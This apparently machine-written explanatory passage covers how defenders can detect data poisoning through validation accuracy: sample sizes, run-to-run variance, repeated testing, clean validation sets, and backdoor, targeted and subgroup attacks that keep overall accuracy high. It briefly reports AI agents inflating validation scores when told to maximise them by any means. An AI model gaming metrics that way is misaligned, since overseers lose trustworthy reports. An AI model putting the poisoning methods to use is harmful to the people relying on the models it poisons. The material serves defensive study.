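The gain from testing two models on the same examples depends on how often they agree. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of examples, a defender needs about 2,500 examples to detect a one-point drop in accuracy. If that share is 10%, the defender needs about 6,200. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows for language tasks that the power of the test depends on the rate of agreement, the size of the drop and the size of the test set. A clean and a poisoned version of the same model may well agree on most examples, which would make a small drop easier to detect.

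Kotawala made 40 comparisons between pairs of language models and found that pairing reduced the required number of examples by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The available tests could reliably detect every gap of more than five points but none of two points or less. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, the smallest difference that paired comparisons could detect was about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001.

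The sample size is easy to get wrong. In Kotawala's worked example, comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% required 1,028 shared examples. Three of five common formulas and software tools led to 515 if the user applied the usual adjustment for pairing, because they gave the variance for one model instead of for the difference between two. A defender who used only 515 examples would be much less likely to notice an attack than they thought.

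### Variation between training runs

Training a neural network starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The baseline therefore depends partly on chance, because another clean run might have produced a slightly better or worse model than the one the defender uses for comparison. Hoeffding's bound still holds, since it applies to whichever model the defender ends up with.

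Random variation between training runs matters little for standard image models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To test whether the highest-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. Most of the variation therefore came from which images happened to be in the test set. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, so true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

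Two such networks scored on the same 10,000 images would typically differ by about 0.2 points, so a one-point drop would stand out. But this applies only to networks that have trained for long enough. When Jordan trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.15 to 0.56 points, and much of this reflected real differences between the networks. Real differences were also larger when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Poisoning creates this kind of mismatch, so poisoned models may vary more than clean ones, although Jordan did not test this.

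Adapting an existing model with a small amount of data can be much less predictable. Khan and Misri trained Laya twice on 20% of their examples, using different seeds, and the scores differed by more than two points. Scores from four runs on the full set differed by at most about 0.1 points. In the fine-tuning project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report, which covers only the choice of test questions.

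In such cases more test data will not help, because the models themselves differ. A defender has to train several models on each dataset and compare the average accuracies. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but averaging five runs per dataset reduces this to 1.0. Five runs are practical for a spam filter but usually not for a large language model, whose developer may have to accept that a drop of a point or two cannot be distinguished from an unlucky run.

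### Testing again and again

A defender who retrains a filter every week and tests it each time with a 5% false-alarm rate will run 52 tests a year. If the tests are independent and the filter is never poisoned, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. People who get several false alarms a year will soon stop investigating alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the 52 tests, so that each has a rate of about 0.1%. This moves the alarm threshold further from the baseline, so detecting a one-point drop from a known 90% takes about 14,000 examples instead of 5,700. The defender also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

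*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that a defender can check as often as they like. The defender first calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate, then chooses a tolerance, which is the extra error they are willing to ignore. As new labelled examples arrive, the test updates a lower limit on the current error rate. It raises an alarm only when this lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance. With an original upper limit of 5% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the defender can be confident that the error rate has passed 7%.

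The method uses a confidence limit that is valid at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone calculates it. With this method, a 95% limit has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, so the total chance of a false alarm stays within 5% however long the monitoring lasts, even if the defender checks after every example.

A test that is valid under continuous monitoring also requires more data. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, switching from a single test to one of this kind multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15.

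Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for a fixed model whose incoming data changes, but retraining on poisoned data changes the model itself. A defender could still use the same kind of test by scoring each week's filter on fresh trusted messages. When conditions change over time, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay the alarm. If a filter is 96% accurate for 40 weeks and 86% accurate for the next 10, its average after 50 weeks is still 94%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of these tests detects a drop. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that also fixes the permitted false-alarm rate first, then aims to shorten the average delay between a real drop and the alarm.

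### Label flipping and backdoors on 2,000 clean images

These considerations affect how to read the results of a small experiment by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three common types of model on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in the same format. The models were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

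In one attack, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to some training images and labelling those images as one class. They measured how often the square made the model choose that class for test images from other classes. Their percentages are shares of the whole training set, so 20% corresponds to a poison budget of 25% of the clean data.

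| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Drop, 5% flipped | Drop, 10% flipped | Drop, 20% flipped | Drop, 20% backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 points | 4.15 points | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 points | 3.55 points | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 points | 0.35 points | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |
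| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 points | 3.20 points | 5.00 points | 0.95 points | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 points | 6.60 points | 6.00 points | 3.30 points | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 points | 0.60 points | 0.20 points | 0.10 points | 100% |

On MNIST, flipping 5% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 points, or 48 of the 2,000 images. This is less than Hoeffding's margin of 2.7 points, but that margin allows for the worst case. At accuracies near 90%, a difference of about 1.6 points between two separate samples of this size would pass a one-sided 5% test. The drop is therefore unlikely to be chance, and it grew steadily as Khan and Abusaqer flipped more labels. A defender with a good baseline would have noticed the attack even at 5%.

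The random forest lost only 0.75 points, or 15 images, with 20% of its labels flipped. A drop this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the two accuracies were measured on separate samples. Its results also fluctuated as the poison increased. On Fashion-MNIST, the drop was smaller at 20% than at 5%, which is hard to explain except as noise. The defender would miss this attack, but it would do very little harm.

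Khan and Abusaqer tested all the models on the same images, so a paired comparison might confirm some of the smaller drops. The poisoned random forest classified 15 fewer images correctly than the clean one. That drop would be significant under McNemar's test if one forest was right and the other wrong on no more than about 70 images. The published results do not include the models' answers to individual images, so nobody can check this from the paper.

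With the backdoor in 20% of its training data, logistic regression lost 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, or five images, yet the white square triggered the backdoor 98.8% of the time. No realistic amount of clean test data would make such a small drop look suspicious. This is consistent with the bound, because the model is almost as accurate as before on images without the square.

The linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST is a possible exception to the pattern that label flipping visibly lowers accuracy and backdoors do not. Its accuracy was 3.3 points lower with a backdoor. Between two separate samples, a drop that large would occur by chance only about 0.8% of the time. But Khan and Abusaqer trained 18 backdoored models. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 13%, so the drop may not be a real effect.

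Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed throughout, so each result comes from one selection of images, one choice of which labels to flip and one training run. Repeating the experiment with other seeds would show how much the drops in accuracy vary, which cannot be determined from the 2,000 test images alone.

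## What makes a validation set trustworthy

A validation set is trustworthy only if its labels are correct, it resembles the data the model will receive in use, and the attacker could neither write to its source nor design the poison to evade it. Developers must also not have reused the set so often that they have fitted their models to it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the validation score can be misleading.

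### Random label errors

Suppose a validation set has ten classes and 10% of its labels are wrong, each replaced at random by one of the other nine. A model with true accuracy *a* then has an expected score of

0.9*a* + (0.1/9)(1 − *a*)

A model that is 90% accurate scores 81.1%. It loses nine points on mislabeled examples that it classified correctly and gains 0.1 points on those where its mistake happens to match the wrong label. A model that is 80% accurate scores 72.2%, so the ten-point gap shrinks by a ninth, to 8.9 points.

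A defender who compared the 81% with a published figure of 90% would suspect an attack that never happened. Scoring a reference model on the same set avoids this, because the label errors lower both scores. The errors still make small drops harder to detect. With a known baseline, detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 12,100 examples with these labels and 5,700 with correct ones.

A defender can still recognise a very good model despite random errors in the validation labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved this for errors that depend only on an example's true class, provided the correct label remains the most common in each class. A perfect model then gets the highest expected score, which is 90% here, and any model that comes close to 90% must be nearly perfect. The proof does not cover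 errors that depend on an example's content, which are the kind an attacker would choose.

Accidental errors are often not random either. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked five crowd workers about each one they checked. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. Most of the errors were systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

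### The same errors in training and validation data

Suppose attackers report newsletters as spam until every newsletter in an organisation's records is mislabelled. Newsletters make up 10% of the mail, and the organisation draws both its training and validation messages from these records. A filter trained on correct labels would be 95% accurate both on newsletters and on other mail. On this validation set, it would match 95% of the labels on other mail but only 5% of those on newsletters, scoring 86% overall.

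A filter trained on the wrong labels learns that newsletters are spam. If it matches 95% of the validation labels on both newsletters and other mail, it scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 86%. The filter trained on correct labels scores 86%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A larger validation set from the same records would also reverse the two results.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, measured a milder case. They gave 40% of a set of CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, in both the training and the validation data, and some images were more likely to be mislabelled than others. On the validation set with these errors, one classifier scored 46.5% and another 45.9%, but with correct labels the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. The 0.6-point difference could be chance, but random errors at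 the same rate would have left the better classifier about 2.3 points ahead.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal among 34 ImageNet models when they looked only at the images whose labels had been corrected. On those images, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the large network NASNet from 1st place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. NASNet had apparently learned the patterns in the labelling mistakes. The overall ranking barely changed, because most labels had been right.

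### A source the attacker cannot write to

To avoid shared errors, a defender needs validation data that the attacker could not influence. A random split of the collected data does not qualify, as unlearnable examples show, and a separate download may not either.

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and five partner agencies describe two ways outsiders can alter public datasets. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images there. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot captures them, leaving no time for corrections. An industry analysis found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

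The agencies advise publishers to attach to each item a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the item's contents. If someone replaces an image, the code no longer matches and the downloader can discard the image. They also recommend digital signatures and a permanent record of where data came from and who changed them. These measures protect data that someone has already checked, but they do not show that the data were clean to begin with.

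### Picking clean examples out of a suspicious dataset

A defender with no independent source of clean data may ask people to find clean examples in the existing data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors, who saw every image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

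Inspectors caught about 92% of the flipped labels and 89% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had changed both the picture and the label. But when the attacker changed only the picture, they missed more than 86% of the poison, while flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, inspection would cut the poisoned share of a set from 10% to 1% for flipped labels, but only to about 9.5% for subtly altered pictures. Inspectors might do better with larger images, since those in CIFAR-10 are tiny.

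Five existing automated methods for selecting clean data were also unreliable, and several did worse than random selection against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues therefore developed Meta-Sift, which searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If most of the data are clean, the training part should end up clean and the other part should contain the poison. In each of the 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned.

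The selection method would not help with a dataset in which every image is perturbed, because there would be no clean images to find. The images it selects may also be more typical of their classes than average, and so easier to classify. That would matter little for a defence that needs only clean examples, but it would make the measured accuracy too high.

### Why some defences need a purer set than an accuracy test does

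Zeng and colleagues wanted a completely clean selection because many defences use one as a reference. Some use it to learn what normal data look like, and others to retrain a poisoned model. The researchers tested five such defences with a clean reference set and then with a slightly poisoned one.

| Defence | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean reference set | Poison added to the set | Result with poison |
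|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images detected (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Separation of backdoored from clean models (higher is better) | 50% | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
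| MW-Net | Accuracy after label flipping (higher is better) | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector perform far worse than guessing. The paper's abstract attributes the failures to "less than 1%" of poison, but only the I-BAU test, at 0.8%, strictly fits that description. MW-Net, the only one of the five defences that protects overall accuracy, was much less fragile. Even with 20% of its reference labels wrong, accuracy was nearly 12 points higher than with no defence.

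A validation set can still measure accuracy usefully when a small part of it is corrupted. Each example counts once and doesn't affect how the others count, so an attacker who corrupts 1% of the set can move the score by at most one percentage point. That could hide a one-point drop in accuracy, but a ten-point drop would still be obvious.

Accuracy tests need many more examples than some defences do. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that the Frequency Detector and MW-Net assume access to 100 clean examples, while MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU assume access to 1,000. De-Pois assumes that the defender has verified 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

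SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, needed only 22 verified images, of which two were known to be poisoned and 20 were clean, two from each class. It compares every training image with these 22 and removes it if it resembles the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. In nine tests with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while removing less than 2% of the training set. The balance between classes mattered more than the number of clean examples. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of balancing them across classes, SAGE removed 1,500–2,200 clean training images, several times as many as with balanced examples.

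An inspector who finds a few poisoned examples should therefore keep them, since they show what to search for. But all of these tests used integrity attacks, so they do not show how well SAGE would work against an availability attack. SAGE's 20 clean images would also be nearly useless for measuring accuracy, since one mistake would change the score by five percentage points.

### Poison designed around the validation set

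Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows the verified examples when preparing the poison. Such an attacker could also defeat an accuracy test by adding correctly labelled copies of the trusted examples to the training data. The model could then memorise them and score well on the test, however much the rest of the poison lowers its accuracy elsewhere.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained models directly on the test data as a check on their experiments. Every model scored 100% on the two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. An attacker who adds copies of the validation examples to a much larger training set may not get such high scores, but would not need them to hide a drop in accuracy.

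Public benchmarks are the most exposed because anyone can download them. A defender can search the training data for copies, but may miss altered versions. The defender is safer keeping the trusted examples secret, or collecting them after the training data is final. The attacker may still guess what kind of examples the defender will choose, but cannot prepare for the specific ones.

### Likeness to real use

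A clean, secret validation set can still differ from the real task. Fregonara and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which researchers made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Existing models did 3–15% worse on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% worse on the new ImageNet images, mainly because the new images were slightly different. A defender who replaced an old validation set with a new one could easily mistake such a drop for a serious attack. The models kept roughly the same ranking on the new images, so scoring a reference model on the new set would help explain the drop.

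Efforts to get correct labels can make a validation set less realistic. When experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images for Northcutt and colleagues, they initially disagreed about 23% of them. A defender who discarded every disputed image would have cleaner labels but an easier test. If poison had shifted the decision boundary only slightly, most of the new errors might be on the ambiguous images the defender had discarded.

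The experts in that study instead discussed the disputed images until they agreed. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. At that rate, one expert would need about 37 hours to label 2,000 images, and having a second expert label each one would double the work.

### Repeated use

The best score among many models is partly luck, so it is biased upward. This bias can become much larger with adaptive reuse, where each score influences what the developers try next.

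In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that a holdout set can overstate a classifier's accuracy if it is also used to choose the classifier's features. They generated training and holdout sets of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random features and a random label per example, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They then kept features that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored more than 63% on the holdout set because each feature matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and combining the features added up these small coincidences.

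Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout set. It compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns only the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts this against a limit on such answers. The developer therefore learns very little about individual holdout examples. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63% result.

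Thresholdout is less convenient when the training data may be poisoned, because a model that fits the poison can score much higher on the training data than on clean data, and nearly every query would then use up some of the budget. The guarantee still holds if the defender replaces the training score with another estimate, which could reduce this problem.

A simpler method tells developers only whether a new model beats the best one so far. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) calculates what this guarantees for 5,000 validation examples, 50 submitted models and at most seven improvements. About 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement. A bound that covers all of them has a margin of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first model. In the paper's experiments on eight tasks, AI agents that developed models with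 only these yes-or-no answers did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

Ordinary reuse often does less harm than the noise experiment might suggest. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 settings on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test score 48% of the time, nearly always because the same model was chosen. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs.

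Deliberately optimising for the validation score is more dangerous. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than 10% better than results on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Even without access to the data, a developer can submit many models and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

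Detailed feedback makes a validation set easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) compared feedback on several criteria with a single score in controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The submission ranked first on the test set failed to be the best on fresh data 95% of the time with the richer feedback, and 49% of the time with a single score.

### Gmail and the "golden" dataset

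Spammers have tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how much they affected the filter. If Google had relied on the same reports to label its validation data, the false labels would have appeared there too, and a filter that had learned from them could have scored well.

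Bursztein advises developers to keep a "golden dataset" of carefully chosen attacks and normal content that represents what the system handles. A new classifier must do well on this set before it is deployed. Bursztein also recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic. This comparison needs no labels, but it shows only how much the decisions have changed, so people still have to check whether the changes are improvements.

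A golden dataset works best if developers keep it private and look only at whether each new filter passes, since this reveals little about the individual messages. Developers also have to add recent mail, because spam changes and a filter that handles the attacks of 2017 perfectly may miss newer ones. Some of this mail may come from attackers, which is acceptable because a realistic test needs real spam, but the people who label the new messages should not rely on users' reports.

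## Damage that overall accuracy does not show

A poisoned model can score well even on a clean, secret and representative validation set, because accuracy is an average over all inputs. If the inputs fall into groups, the overall accuracy drop is the sum of each group's drop multiplied by its share of the data, so an attack that ruins accuracy on a small group barely lowers the average. An attack that affects only inputs missing from the validation set doesn't lower the measured accuracy at all.

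### Errors on one input or one trigger

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular input, such as one photograph of a fish. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this with correctly labeled images. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and its last layer divides the space of possible features into classes. The attacker slightly alters a few pictures of hooks so that their features surround those of the fish. People still see hooks and label them "hook". From these pictures, the network learns to classify the small region of feature space around the fish as "hook", so it misclassifies the fish too. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned, even though the attacker had no access to the victim's network.

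The rest of the feature space hardly changes, so other images keep their labels. Even if the fish were among 10,000 trusted images, the mistake would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Such attacks are less dependable than early results suggested. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated this attack and an older one. In roughly their original settings, the attacks succeeded 88% and 92% of the time, respectively. When the victim also used standard random flips and crops of the training images, the rates fell to 19% and 51%. But an attack that works half the time is no easier to detect from overall accuracy.

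A backdoor is even harder to find by testing accuracy. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the total is above zero. An attacker gets a made-up word into training messages marked "legitimate", and the filter learns a weight of −20 for it. Spam that contains the word gets through. Messages without the word never use that weight, so their scores stay almost the same. Neural networks can learn visual triggers in a similar way. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a network classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100, but classifies ordinary stop signs correctly.

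Collecting more trusted examples does not help if none of them contains the trigger. This is why the white-square trigger in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment could work almost every time while lowering one model's accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

The harmful inputs can also be a whole category that the developers never listed. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) considers an attacker who adds examples of an unlisted class to the training data under one of the listed labels. For example, a road sign classifier might have no label for level crossings and learn from poisoned data to label them "priority road". A trusted set built from the list of known signs would contain no level crossings, so the classifier could score perfectly on it. The trusted set is also flawed here, because it does not represent all the signs the classifier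 will have to process on the road.

### Why attackers want accuracy to stay high

Researchers who design targeted and backdoor attacks usually try to keep overall accuracy unchanged. The attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) wants a model that behaves normally on ordinary images and fails only on those with a trigger. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes targeted attacks as harder to detect because they cause no significant loss of performance.

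In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on malware detectors that aims to preserve overall performance for the same reason, to keep the poisoning hard to detect during validation and use. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, and the poisoned detectors misclassified 92% of them on average. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines how much malware they catch with how often their alarms are right, fell by at most 0.15 points.

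These design choices support the claim that a visible accuracy drop reveals an attack, since attackers would otherwise have less reason to avoid the drop. But the evidence is indirect, because it shows what researchers expect defenders to check, not how well defenders check it. Attackers have another reason to preserve accuracy, since a backdoor is useless if the developer rejects the model as inaccurate.

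### When a group makes up 2% of the data

Many attacks fall between ruining one prediction and ruining all of them. Suppose a spam filter is 95% accurate on all mail, and 2% of the mail is in a particular language. An attacker lowers accuracy on that language by 60 points, to 35%, and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall accuracy drop is

0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 0 = 1.2 points

The filter used to make 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 messages and now makes 6,200. All 1,200 extra mistakes are on the 2,000 messages in that language, where mistakes rose from 100 to 1,300.

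A defender who knew the clean baseline exactly would need about 2,200 trusted messages to have an 80% chance of noticing the overall drop. Five trusted messages in the affected language would be enough to detect the damage there. If the defender raises an alarm when the filter gets at least two of the five wrong, a clean filter sets it off about 2% of the time and the poisoned one about 95% of the time.

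Overall accuracy still limits how much accuracy a large group can have lost. If a defender can show that overall accuracy has fallen by at most *D* points, and no group has improved, then a group with share *s* of the data has lost at most *D*/*s* points. If *D* is 2.2, a group that makes up half the data can have lost at most 4.4 points and a group that makes up 10% at most 22, but a group that makes up 2% could have lost all its accuracy.

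### Attacks on subgroups

Jagielski and colleagues measured this kind of harm in their study of subpopulation attacks. They distinguished target damage, the rise in error within the chosen group, from collateral damage, the rise in error outside it. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage.

The attacker adds examples from the target group with a wrong label. If the group is distinct enough, the model learns the wrong label for that group without applying it elsewhere. The attacker can choose a group by recorded characteristics such as age or education, or train a separate network on similar data and look for clusters of inputs that the network represents similarly. Clusters usually made better targets. When attacks on a face dataset used twice as many poisoned examples as there were group members, they raised the error by an average of 33.5 points in the five worst-hit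 clusters, compared with 19.2 in the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age.

In the worst case, adding 126 mislabelled images, equal to 0.5% of the 25,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images, raised the error in one cluster by about 74 percentage points. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters in each dataset, with one poisoned example per cluster member. The attacked models were large pretrained networks adapted to each task. For UTKFace, the task was to classify photographs of faces by gender. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming the defender knows the clean baseline.

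| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Group's share of the data | Drop in the group | Drop elsewhere | Overall drop | Trusted examples needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points | 1.7 points | 2,600 |
| UTKFace | 96.3% | 0.5% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points | 3.1 points | 280 |
| IMDB reviews | 91.3% | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 10,300 |

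Most of the overall drop in accuracy came from outside the attacked group. On UTKFace, the attacked faces account for only about 0.2 of the 3.1 points, and a defender could detect the overall drop with a fairly small trusted set. Some of the loss outside the group may be ordinary variation between training runs, since accuracy there rose slightly in one of the other tests. Even so, these attacks were easier to detect than their effect on the group alone would suggest. A defender who noticed the drop would still not know that accuracy had fallen far more for one group than for the rest.

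The attacker in these tests also knew the type of network the victim used. When Jagielski and colleagues found the clusters with a different network, the worst damage on CIFAR-10 fell from 74 points to about 16.

Some of the groups were recognisable sets of people. In census data, the accuracy of income predictions for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for people in one age group whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern. That drop was exactly 40 points at three levels of poison, which suggests that the test set contained very few of these faces, since two mistakes on five photographs would give the same figure.

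Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms cannot resist such attacks. These algorithms decide how to label each group using only that group's training examples. If *n* examples fall into *k* groups, the smallest group has at most *n*/*k* of them. An attacker can add a mislabelled counterpart for each of these, and the algorithm then cannot tell which half is genuine. With 25,000 examples and 100 groups, this takes at most 250 poisoned examples. The proof covers only defences that run without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied and carefully annotated validation set could overcome this limit, provided the defender knows which groups an attacker might choose.

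### Attacks on one class

A whole class is the easiest kind of group to check, because the labels already identify its members. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) describes two attacks on pretrained networks that a victim trains further. The first makes the network assign almost everything to one class. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73%, a drop that is obvious in overall accuracy. The second aims to lower accuracy on one class while preserving it on the others.

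In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the victim class, poisoning half the training images lowered accuracy on trucks by 51.14 points. No other class lost more than 5.27 points, and accuracy on aeroplanes rose by 7.07, probably because the poison trained the network to label trucks "airplane" and so to use that label more readily. Flipping the labels of the truck images instead lowered accuracy on trucks by only 8.01 points.

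With ten equally common classes, the changes average out to an overall drop of about 5.5 points, which a defender could normally detect with a few hundred trusted images. On ImageNet, where the attacker added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, the victim class lost 62 points. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, that loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.062 points, and a defender would need about three million trusted images to detect it. The attack also affected other ImageNet classes more than Zhao and Lao wanted, so the actual overall drop may have been larger.

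Rare classes are vulnerable in the same way even when a dataset has only a few classes. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from sound recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, the network classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

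Dahme argues that an attack on one class can never lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. That limit holds for errors on the class itself, but the experiments on subgroups show that errors elsewhere can add much more. It is also surprising that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network already confused many trucks with something other than cars, or other classes happened to improve. The clean network was only about three points better than one that always predicted "car". Dahme also reports relabelling 192 truck recordings in another test, although the training set had only about 182. The general point about rare classes is sound, but the exact figures deserve caution.

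### Measuring each group separately

The obvious remedy is to calculate accuracy for each class or group as well as overall. In Dahme's experiment, a table of correct and incorrect answers for each vehicle would have exposed the attack. The same check could work for ImageNet. Suppose a clean network is 75% accurate on every class, and the defender has 20 trusted images of each class and flags any class on which the network gets six or fewer right. The chance of wrongly flagging even one of the 1,000 classes would be only about 3%, and the defender would almost certainly flag a class whose accuracy had fallen by 62 points. This check takes 20,000 images instead of three million.

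Smaller drops take more examples to detect. To notice a fall from 90% to 80% in one group, a defender needs about 70 examples from it. If the group makes up 2% of the data, a random sample has to contain about 3,500 examples to include that many. Collecting examples from the group on purpose takes less work, but the defender then has to weight the groups by their real shares when calculating overall accuracy.

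Testing many groups leads to false alarms, just as testing every week does. Dividing the permitted 5% false-alarm rate among 100 groups raises the requirement from 70 examples per group to about 175, or 17,500 in total. Each group also needs its own clean baseline, since some groups are harder to classify than others.

It is harder to know which groups to measure. Race and age together divide the faces in UTKFace into 20 groups, and adding gender would make 40. Each further characteristic multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer faces in each. The clusters that made the best targets may not match any recorded characteristic. A defender could cluster the trusted data too, but a different network or number of clusters would group the faces differently. If a damaged group is spread evenly over five of the defender's clusters and makes up a tenth of each, a 60-point drop in the group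 appears as a 6-point drop in each cluster.

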